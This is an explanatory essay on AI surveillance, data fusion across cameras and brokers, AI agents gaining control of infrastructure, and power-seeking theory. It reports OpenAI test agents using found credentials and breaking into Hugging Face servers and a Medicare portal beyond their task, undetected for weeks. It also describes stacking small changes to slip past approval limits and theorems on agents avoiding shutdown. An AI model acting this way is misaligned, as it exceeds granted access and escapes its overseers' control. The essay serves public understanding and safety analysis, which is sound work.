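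Even these scores come from tests much smaller than a real city. The dataset that *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (2025) calls "city-scale" covers vehicles at ten road junctions, with 40 cameras. *CalibFree* (2026) uses a dataset with four to six overlapping indoor cameras and 28 people. The dataset for the AI City Challenge 2024, a research contest, is far larger, with 953 cameras and 2,491 computer-generated people, but it is split into 90 separate scenes with about ten cameras each.

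Errors also accumulate along a route. If errors were independent, a tracker that made each link correctly 95 per cent of the time would get a route of ten links entirely right only 60 per cent of the time. Eurasia Review points out that well-known benchmarks do not test for this. MOTChallenge, a standard contest, gives people a new number when they leave a camera's view and return. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology excluded tracking across successive cameras from the original scope of its tests of faces in video. A product could therefore do very well in both and still send guards after the wrong person.

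### Storing and searching the results

The data software extracts from video takes up much less space than the video itself. A face template of 512 numbers needs about two kilobytes, so ten million templates fit in about 20 gigabytes, roughly the size of one day of compressed video from one camera. An operator can therefore delete recordings after a month and still keep a searchable record of everyone who passed.

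Older systems let police search by time, place and a few fixed categories, such as shirt colour. Newer models represent images and sentences in the same space of numbers, so the words "man with a red rucksack pushing a bicycle" are close to pictures of such a man. When an officer types the description, the software ranks the stored images by similarity to it, so some image always comes first, even if no such man was there.

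Independent field tests of this kind of search are scarce, and a language model that summarises the results can introduce further errors. In Eurasia Review's hospital example, if a nurse is seen in the lobby, the summary might say that she came from the pharmacy, even though nobody saw her make that journey. Once that claim is in a shift report, correcting the tracker does not remove it.

### What phones, cars and meters add

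Other devices can fill the gaps between cameras, because many transmit an identifier. A phone contacts nearby masts wherever it goes, and apps may record its position to within a few metres. Phones also send Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that a receiver in a doorway can log, although most newer phones vary the addresses they broadcast to make tracking harder.

Number-plate readers work where face recognition usually cannot, such as on a motorway at night. New York's readers produce about three million records a day, which police keep for at least five years. In a May 2026 FlaglerLive article, Jess Reia, a technology policy scholar, describes how suppliers such as Flock Safety collect readings from many American towns. Software compares the readings with lists of suspects' vehicles and instantly alerts local police to any match. Flock credits its cameras with reducing crime in cities such as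 San Francisco. Reia writes that the few peer-reviewed studies find little evidence that the readers reduce violent crime, though they seem to help solve car thefts.

Household devices reveal more about whether anyone is at home than about who they are. An electricity meter that reports every 15 minutes shows roughly when people get up, go out and return. In 2018 a US federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search under the Constitution by collecting such readings, but that the search was reasonable.

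Suppose the tracker gives only a 50% chance that the woman at the second camera is Byrne. If Byrne's phone contacted the nearest mast in the same minute, the match becomes much more likely. But her daughter may have borrowed the phone, just as her husband may be driving the car. A system that assumes every device is with its owner can therefore treat one mistaken identification as evidence for another.

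### One million faces

Like tests for a rare illness, accurate face searches can produce mostly false alerts, because so few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. Suppose one million faces pass a city's cameras in a day. Ten belong to people on the watchlist, and the software identifies nine of them. It wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others, which makes 100 false alerts. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8 per cent, are right, although the software classified 99.99 per cent of the faces correctly.

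Published error rates fall both above and below this assumption. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from London and Cardiff in which 401 recruits, mostly extras and police cadets, walked past cameras almost 4,000 times among ordinary crowds. With a watchlist of about 180,000 images and a match threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised recruits who were on the list 89 per cent of the time. When the laboratory took the recruits off the list and ran the video again, the software produced seven false alerts, about one for every 570 passes.

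Real watchlists are shorter, and the number of false alerts is proportional to the list's length. The laboratory therefore scaled its result down to one false alert in 5,700 passes for a list of 18,000 images, and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. These estimates are rough because all seven alerts came from three people.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports much better figures. The force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and counted ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. The table applies each rate to the same million faces.

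| Source of the false-alert rate | False alerts per million faces | Correct alerts, if the software catches nine of ten wanted people |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 of 109 |
| National Physical Laboratory, list of 18,000 | 175 | 9 of 184 |
| National Physical Laboratory, list of 1,800 | 18 | 9 of 27 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 3 | 9 of 12 |

The Metropolitan Police did better than 9 correct alerts in 12. POST reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts, or 99.5 per cent, were correct. This is partly because the force concentrates its cameras on areas with more crime, where wanted people are more common. It correctly flagged almost 700 people per million faces, rather than nine.

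Police spent £320,000 on a face recognition trial on London's railways and scanned more than 500,000 faces, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The trial led to one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. The rate of false matches was about as low as in the rest of London.

Outsiders cannot easily check such figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 people in a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Statewatch objects in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had not released the full evaluation. Police counts also leave out the wanted people who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows how many there were.

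False matches affect some groups more than others. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police system wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the laboratory found a similar pattern when it set the match threshold slightly lower than usual. With the list of 180,000, black women set off false alerts on 2.7 per cent of their passes, while white recruits set off none. At the usual threshold there were only seven alerts to compare, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that a test of the UK's retrospective search tool found false-positive rates of 0.04 per cent for white people and 5.5 per cent for black people.

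False matches become much more common when a system is meant to name everyone. The National Physical Laboratory's result amounts to about one false match per 100 million comparisons. If comparisons were independent and the threshold stayed the same, a list of 18 million people would give roughly one passer-by in six a false match. A list of the world's 8.2 billion people would give each passer-by about 80. A higher threshold would reduce these numbers but miss more people. The system could reduce them while missing fewer people if it used its other sensors to compare each face only with people whose phones were nearby, which would shrink the list from billions to thousands.

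### Three city systems

Hundreds of US police departments run real-time crime centres, rooms where staff watch live feeds and search records during an incident. Many now use Fusus, a cloud platform from Axon, a public-safety technology company. NPR's *Flock is catching flak* reports that such software combines number-plate readers, body and dashboard cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors, and the cameras of private businesses that opt in. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled.

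Police value joined systems mostly for the time they save. A captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that his analysts could work with 40 separate systems, but more slowly. In Greenville County, South Carolina, a lieutenant said that combining city footage with license plate data helped to find a man who had shot an officer. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks this ease removes a safeguard, because following someone once took enough officers and hours to limit how often police did it. Both views are probably accurate, since joined systems speed up searches made without good reason as well as justified ones.

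New York's police went further by joining sensors to their own files. They built the Domain Awareness System with Microsoft and announced it for the whole city in 2012. By the end of that decade, it connected some 18,000 cameras with plate readers, gunshot detectors and radiation sensors. Officers could also search records of about 54 million emergency calls, 11 million arrests and two million warrants, and much of this information was available on their phones. E. S. Levine, Jessica Tisch and two colleagues estimated in 2017 that the system saved the department $50 million a year and made the police better at fighting crime. All four had worked on the system, and savings in staff time are easier to calculate than crimes prevented.

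Hong Kong police switched on face recognition in the SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. They had installed about 5,000 cameras since 2024 and plan to have 60,000 by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. The Standard's *Police to activate facial recognition on SmartView security cameras next week* (2026) reports that the network also takes in about 6,000 feeds from other government agencies and public institutions. The first shopping malls may connect their cameras by the end of the year.

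Police credit the cameras with helping solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests. Those results predate face recognition, so they are evidence for ordinary CCTV and the officers who watched it. Commissioner Joe Chow declined to disclose technical details of the new software, saying criminals could exploit them. Without an error rate, nobody outside the force can repeat the calculation above for Hong Kong.

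The Standard's *Hong Kong police to introduce AI facial recognition to Smart View* (2026) reports that officers will be able to search past footage for a suspect's face or request an alert whenever a listed person passes a camera. The alerts are intended mainly for finding missing people, such as those with dementia. Face recognition takes too much computing power to run on every camera, so police will use it on particular cameras as cases require. Before officers see footage, police apply an internal test of whether they need it to solve the crime and whether the number of cameras and the period are proportionate. Police delete ordinary recordings within 30 days but will keep facial data longer, reportedly for about 180 days.

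That longer period makes retrospective searches more powerful but less reliable. If the network stored ten million face sightings a day, it would hold 1.8 billion after 180 days. At the National Physical Laboratory's false-match rate, a search for one suspect would then return about 18 false matches. Some might show the same lookalike repeatedly, and an investigator could mistake that person's routine for the suspect's.

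### Xinjiang's police platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform covers Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in north-west China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch described the platform in 2018. In 2019 it published an analysis of the phone app that officials used with the platform, which it had reverse-engineered with help from the German security firm Cure53.

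The platform drew on cameras, some with face recognition or infrared, and on devices that collected the addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supplied identity-card numbers and number plates, and officials added records on vehicles, health, family planning and banking. The platform flagged people for reasons such as using a phone registered to someone else, staying abroad too long or consuming an unusual amount of electricity. It then sent officials instructions to investigate. Human Rights Watch found that many of these flags appeared to come from simple "if A, then B" rules. For instance, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, officials should investigate the driver.

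Officials still collected much of the information themselves, using phones. The app prompted them to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice, often after a home visit. When the platform flagged high electricity use, an official had to go and ask about it, then enter the answer. The platform also supervised these officials by scoring them through the app on how well they completed their tasks.

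This crude combination was enough to cause enormous harm. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked police bulletin covering one week in June 2017, when the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. This was misuse rather than loss of control. The best public evidence dates from 2017 to 2019, and the software may be much better now.

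### Four routes to a global system

No publicly known platform joins sensors and records in this way across many countries. Hong Kong and Xinjiang each have a single police authority that can order other bodies to connect. A global system would need some substitute for that authority, and there are four plausible ways to get one.

Governments in different countries can buy the same platform. In 2019 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington counted 73 agreements in 52 countries for Huawei's "safe city" systems, which combine cameras, communications and a command centre. Chinese companies built Ecuador's emergency network, which had more than 4,000 cameras, and the *New York Times* reported that its feeds also went to the country's domestic intelligence agency. These exports spread a method of surveillance without pooling the data, but the supplier may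 still be able to reach each system, because it often needs remote access to repair and update the software.

Commercial data brokers already operate across borders without any treaty. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2024 that Gravy Analytics, a location-data company, claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion mobile devices. Such data usually carry an advertising number instead of a name, but de Montjoye's study of phone records showed that this gives people little protection. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) counts brokers and unsecured data among the main risks in the United States, which has no national privacy law. Brokers' coverage is wide but patchy, because it depends on which apps people install and what their phones allow those apps to record.

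A single supplier can also serve many operators. UK police forces mainly buy face recognition from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST. Each force may keep its own watchlist and data, but a fault in one product could affect many forces at once. A supplier can also quickly join separate customers' cameras into one network. Reia writes that US Customs and Border Protection recently gained access to more than 80,000 Flock cameras. This required only a change in permissions, because the readings were already on Flock's servers.

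Governments can also agree to exchange data directly. Interpol's network connects police in 196 countries, and each country decides what to contribute. Prüm II, a 2024 European Union law, adds facial images to the data that national police can search in one another's files. A search returns possible matches, and police receive personal details only after someone has confirmed one. The United States has asked the countries in its visa-waiver programme for access to biometric records and set a deadline of the end of 2026. These agreements allow searches for particular people, which is far short of a shared live feed, but a system that could run millions of searches a day would not need a copy of the underlying files.

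### What keeps the data apart

Even a government with strong control over its officials can struggle to join their records. Jelena Große-Bley and Genia Kostka studied digital government in Shenzhen, one of China's most advanced smart cities, in 2021. They found that old habits of data management and bureaucratic practice were at least as great an obstacle as the technology. Departments had built up separate stores of data and had reasons not to give them up. The city was still gradually centralising data, so lower offices risked becoming mere users of a city platform. Shenzhen is evidence that data silos slow a project down, but that political pressure can erode them.

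Laws also make it harder to join systems across borders. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Russia requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in Russia. The European Union bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with some exceptions. Eurasia Review notes that these rules do not automatically cover tracking without biometrics, so software that tracks a person by their coat may be lawful even where facial recognition is banned.

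States also keep data from their rivals. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has prohibited or restricted sales of bulk sensitive data, including precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices, to China, Russia and four other countries. Such rules make a single system covering both the United States and China much less likely than separate systems shared among allies.

AI reduces some of this friction. It helps most with incompatible records, because a language model can recognise that two fields with different names in different languages both contain a birth date. It can also match records that have no fields in common, as in Lermen and colleagues' experiments. Without merging the databases, an AI agent with an account on each could query them in turn and combine the answers, much as Paul Baran had feared.

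AI does much less to overcome a lack of legal authority or an agency's wish to guard its data. It may even strengthen that wish, since data become more valuable once a model can read them. US officials had computers that could do the SAVE matching long before 2025, and the lawsuits were mainly about whether they had the right to do it, which software cannot give them. But where a company already holds many customers' data, as Flock does, a contract or an administrator's setting may be enough to connect the data, without any agreement between the cities or countries concerned.

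## How an AI system moves from reading data to operating infrastructure

A system that stores and searches profiles can stop a pump or block a payment only if it also has a way to send commands and an account with permission to send them. Engineers can supply both by building an agent around a language model.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. In an agent, an ordinary program runs the model repeatedly and turns some of its text into actions. For example, a water company might use an agent to keep a storage tank about three-quarters full.

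The loop begins when the program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the latest reading, which shows that the tank is 60 per cent full. The model predicts that people will use more water at breakfast, so it plans to run pump 2 faster. It then calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name, the pump and the new speed. The program checks the request and sends the command to the pump through an account that the company has set up. The program then adds the result to the model's text, which the model uses to plan its next step. The loop may repeat hundreds of times before an employee looks at it.

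The model checks the tank and speeds up the pump in much the same way, by writing a line of text. The agent can change only what the program's tools and its own account allow.

Barrett and colleagues look for faults in each part of a control loop like this one: the controller and its picture of the process, the sensors, the actuators that carry out commands, and the delays between them. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, even an agent that reasons perfectly will keep pumping until the tank overflows. If readings arrive 20 minutes late, the agent won't immediately see the effect of speeding up the pump and may speed it up again. Barrett and colleagues also point out that an AI system can be both a controller and a process that others control. The agent controls the pump while employees try to control the agent, and a fault in either loop can flood the street.

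### From reading to acting

A company can widen an agent's access in stages, which form a ladder.

| Level of access | What the water company's agent does | What must happen before a pump changes speed |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looks up tank levels and maintenance logs | An employee decides what to do and enters the command |
| Advice | Recommends a new speed | An employee agrees and enters the command |
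| Action with approval | Prepares the command | An employee approves it |
| Action without approval | Sends the command | Nothing |

Moving from advice to action with approval gives the agent a working connection to the pump. The agent may be able to use that connection without approval, as with the city assistant's link to the traffic signals. The change looks small because an employee still decides.

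Companies can also end up letting an AI system operate infrastructure on its own without quite deciding to. A manager who is tired of approving 200 changes a night might let the agent make any change of less than 5 per cent without approval. The agent could then raise a pump's speed by almost 28 per cent through five successive increases of just under 5 per cent, and the manager would probably have wanted to review a change that large.

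### The boundary between office and plant

The water company's office systems handle email, billing and maintenance records. A second set of computers, called operational technology, runs the physical equipment. These computers range from small controllers beside the pumps to the screens in the control room.

Operators once kept plant and office networks separate by not connecting them. When managers wanted live data from the plant, engineers put a buffer zone between the networks. A server there collects readings and passes copies to the office, while firewalls block most traffic in the other direction. Some plants use a data diode, a device that can physically transmit only one way.

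The boundary between office and control systems limited the damage at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US east coast. In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers on the company's office network. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, partly because it feared they might reach the pipeline's controls. Investigators found no sign that they had. The shutdown left filling stations without fuel, although the pipeline's machinery was unharmed.

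Attackers in Ukraine spent months in the office networks of three regional electricity companies, stole employees' logins and used them to cross from there into the control systems. In December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours.

AI gives companies new reasons to connect office and plant systems. An assistant that plans maintenance needs the office's work orders and the plant's readings, and one that saves energy needs electricity prices and access to the pumps. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that such software links can bypass physical isolation.

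### Records that give access

The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline got in through an old remote-access account. Its password had leaked, and the account required no second proof of identity. An AI system that collects private data could find passwords and keys in that data and use them to gain access that nobody has granted it. Employees put passwords in emails and support tickets, and programmers leave access keys (long strings that programs use in place of passwords) in code.

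Ordinary personal facts can work in a similar way, because many organisations use them to check who is calling. In 2015 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, discovered that thieves had used stolen personal data to pass the identity checks on its website. It later estimated that they might have obtained the records of more than 700,000 taxpayers. A system that held a full profile of Katherine Byrne would know her birth date, old addresses and recent payments. If she worked for the water company, the system might be able to use these facts to persuade the help desk to reset her password.

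OpenAI's agents have already used data in this way. On 10 July 2026, one of them found 14 user credentials for Hugging Face in a public dataset and shared them with the others, according to OpenAI. Inside OpenAI's own network, agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Each credential can open a system that contains more credentials. Companies can break this chain with keys that expire quickly and logins that require a physical device, but these protections must also cover old and forgotten accounts.

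### What operators have let AI do

AI already acts on payments without human approval. When somebody pays by card, a machine-learning model scores the payment for fraud in a fraction of a second, and the bank's software can refuse it before any employee sees it. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that let AI agents pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets.

In most published examples from electricity grids, AI analyses data or advises staff but does not operate equipment. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of software that uses generative AI to analyse equipment outage reports, which engineers had previously read themselves. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has designed eGridGPT, an assistant that would advise control-room staff after testing its suggestions in a simulation. Automatic equipment has balanced grids and disconnected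 faulty lines for decades without human approval, but it mostly follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect.

South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses AI to run much of its Hwaseong treatment plant, including chemical dosing. Google's move from using AI for advice to letting it control equipment is well documented at its data centres, though these are not a public utility. In 2016 an AI system recommended cooling settings, which employees applied. By 2018 the system was changing the settings itself, within safety limits that a separate local system checked, and employees could take back control at any time.

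The AI systems known to act without human approval are mostly narrow. A fraud model, for example, can only produce a score, whereas an agent built on a general-purpose model can read email, write code and look for another method when the first one fails. Public examples of such agents running a power or water plant without human approval are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because operators have good reasons not to publish how their control systems work.

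In December 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia and several allies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise plant operators to understand the risks of AI, check whether a task needs it, set rules for testing and responsibility, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They say language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in a plant. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant over designs that give an AI system permanent access to it.

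The guidance is voluntary and fairly general. Thapa and colleagues cite it among frameworks that offer useful principles but limited help with old equipment, supplier-controlled models and plants that cannot stop for tests. They say such principles often omit how operators should record evidence, when they should switch to a fallback and how they can undo a change. An instruction to keep a human in charge doesn't specify who may switch off the assistant at night, or whether the plant can run without it.

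### A false bulletin and a power cut

Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and identified five "risk dynamics", recurring ways in which advanced AI changes the security of infrastructure. They illustrate these dynamics with a hypothetical electricity company that buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise its control room. The assistant reads manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and supplier bulletins.

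In one version of the example, an attacker uses AI to write a false bulletin that closely resembles a real one. The review calls this capability emergence, because AI makes such work cheaper and easier. The attacker then plants the bulletin in a source the assistant retrieves documents from, which is an infiltration pathway.

Later, during an emergency, the assistant relies on the bulletin and recommends a change that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure. An engineer who is short of time and surrounded by alarms accepts it. Thapa and colleagues classify this as a failure of control authority, since the engineer has the final say but no realistic chance to use it well. The change strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other software reuses the same false information, so the failure spreads by cross-system propagation. Recovery, which depends on response capacity, is slow because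 the company and its supplier are unsure who is responsible and neither has a plan for this kind of incident.

A small change to one relay setting could shut down several power lines. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, share a load of 960, so each carries 320. If one fails, the other two carry 480 each, which is still safe. But suppose that, on the assistant's advice, the engineer has set the protective relay on one line to disconnect it at 450. Nothing happens for weeks, because the line normally carries only 320. When another line fails, the load on this one rises to 480 and the relay disconnects it, even though it could have carried that load safely. The last line then has to carry all 960 megawatts, nearly twice its limit, so it shuts down too.

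The assistant in this example was at the advice level and never had access to a switch. Its error passed from the office to the plant through the engineer. An out-of-date manual could lead to the same recommendation without an attacker.

No one knows how often failures spread between systems in this way. Only 23 of the 226 sources covered the problem, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence comparatively sparse and stress that their counts measure how much researchers have written about a subject, not how often it happens. The example is best read as a plausible chain of events, and operators can check each link in their own systems.

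### One model in many places

Several electricity companies may buy assistants that run on the same model. Thapa and colleagues warn that a single compromise of that model, or of its update service, could then affect all of them at once.

Suppose 20 neighbouring companies each have an assistant that gives dangerous advice on one day in a hundred. If the assistants fail independently, five or more will fail on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all 20 fail because of one flaw in a shared model, they will fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second no company can borrow power or repair crews from an unaffected neighbour. Real systems would fall between these two cases, because each company gives the model different documents and instructions.

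When many organizations rely on the same software, one fault can disrupt many of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Customers of AI products may not know that they share a component, because two suppliers can build differently named products on the same model. Thapa and colleagues note that tools for listing the parts of an AI system are still immature.

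### The outages of November 2026

A series of failures in the United States showed how far a technical fault can spread even when no attacker appears to be involved. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide the next day. By 17 November, outages had hit JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

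The FAA traced the ground stop to El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician didn't know about a fault in the main fibre line and forced the installation through, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A flood of signals then spread through the network via a backup line. It disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

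After the nationwide ground stop, the FAA disabled the suspect function on roughly 60 other routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. It could do this because it knew where those routers were. A company that doesn't know which AI model its suppliers use could not respond as quickly to a flaw in that model.

Officials and companies found no evidence of malicious activity behind the outages. Intelligence, homeland security and FBI officials told Congress that the failures were unrelated, according to The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common cause was very unlikely but not yet ruled out. Independent confirmation was scarce at first. Hanson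 (2026) pointed out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the federal board that reviews major cyber incidents had been empty since January 2025, so the affected institutions largely investigated themselves. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the FAA's contractor.

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA outage to patches for a flaw found with AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks gave a similar explanation. If AI uncovers flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, hurried repairs could cause outages.

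The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that AI had probably caused the outages by rewriting code in systems that were too slow for it. He was repeating what an unnamed contact in the technology industry had told him, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The FAA's findings do not support that explanation for the ground stop.

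### What agents reached without permission

The clearest evidence about AI agents themselves comes from OpenAI's tests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack log contained more than 17,000 events.

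The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its users download. When the company published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

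Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, and linked it to the break-in the next day. It had missed earlier chances. A team at OpenAI had seen agents use the internet without permission in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty investigated and advised that the test could continue.

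The breach of a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, was much smaller but went unnoticed for longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. It also read some of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, or had kept access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

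OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The Australian government did not know about the breach for 12 weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that without the email the breach might never have been discovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

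Both incidents involved unreleased models running without the usual safeguards, so they probably overstate what an ordinary customer's agent would do. The Medicare agent gained write access to a government server, although reading public data should have been enough for its research task. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about detection. The agent's owner took weeks to discover the access, and the government learned of it only because the owner reported it.

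### What still works by hand

None of these agents ran physical infrastructure. Hugging Face stores models and datasets, and the Medicare portal publishes statistics. A sceptic can add that many plants do not depend on computers alone, because they have hand-operated valves and safety devices wired directly to the equipment. In the water company's tank, for example, a float switch could cut power to the pump when the water rose too high. The switch would work even if the level sensor had failed, and the agent could not override it with a command.

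Past failures support this argument. In Ukraine, crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. During the FAA outage, some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

This is good reason to doubt that an agent could easily cause a flood or an explosion at a well-protected plant. It is less reassuring where the safety system is itself a computer. In 2017 attackers reached the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. Manual operation requires trained people at every site, and there may be too few if a shared model fails in many places at once. No manual system could handle card payments at anything near their normal volume.

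Safety devices also protect against little other than physical danger. An AI system could cut off the electricity to one street, or refuse one woman's card, while keeping every cable and pump within its physical limits, so no relay or float switch would trip.

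## How knowledge and access could become power

An AI system that can block a person's payment card has power over that person, but not over the people who run the system. It could gain power over its operators too by seeking more access, because access helps with whatever task it has, or by using private information to threaten or persuade people. People might also hand it one decision after another until taking those decisions back would be too disruptive.

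### Why most goals favour more access

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems, even one built to play chess, would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. Final goals can differ as widely as chess and medicine, but a few instrumental goals help with nearly all of them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping the final goal unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

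Such means would be useful even to the water company's agent, whether or not it desired power for its own sake. It can't keep the tank three-quarters full if somebody switches it off. It could predict demand better with readings from every household's meter, and meet demand more reliably if it controlled the next town's pumps.

An AI system with a modest goal soon gains little from more data or resources. If its goal is to keep a water level within a centimetre of a target, another million meter readings hardly help once it can do that. Bostrom argues that an agent can always make itself slightly more certain of success, so even a modest goal leaves some use for extra resources. This is logically correct, but it matters only if the agent gives no weight to the harm that taking those resources does to everyone else.

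### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and four colleagues formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled the world as a finite set of states, with an agent that moves between them by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximises total reward, with the weight on rewards multiplied at each step by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

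They defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over goals, and the fraction rescales the result so that it doesn't grow merely because the agent looks further ahead.

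Suppose an agent must choose between letting its operators switch it off, which leads to one permanent outcome, and continuing to run, which lets it pick any of three others. Each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient (its discount factor γ is close to 1). On average, being off is worth 0.5 and the best of the other three outcomes is worth 0.75, so staying on gives the agent more power. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal for three goals in four. If a running agent could choose among 99 outcomes, staying on would be optimal for 99 goals in 100.

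The theorems do not depend on those particular random numbers. They apply when one choice leaves a smaller set of outcomes available, and those outcomes match part of the larger set available after another choice. Swapping the rewards of matching outcomes then turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. In that sense, at least as many goals favour the choice that keeps more outcomes open as favour the other. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that do not choose optimally, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

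None of this shows that a trained model will seek power. The theorems are about most possible goals, but developers do not pick a model's goal at random. By training it on examples and correcting it, they may produce one of the minority of goals for which switching off on request is best. A language model may also lack a well-defined reward for each state of the world. Turner himself has argued that reward during training shapes a model's habits but need not become what the model pursues.

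Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind tried to narrow this gap in 2023. They assumed that an agent's goal is drawn at random from those that fit its training, and showed that the agent would then probably avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Their result still depends on a random choice, though from a smaller set of goals. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption of random goals for the sake of argument and found that agents would be biased towards keeping their goals, leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for predicting catastrophe.

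The theorems are good evidence that a misaligned system would often have a use for data and access, but they don't give the probability that a trained system will take them. Researchers have to test real models to estimate that probability.

### Threats based on private email

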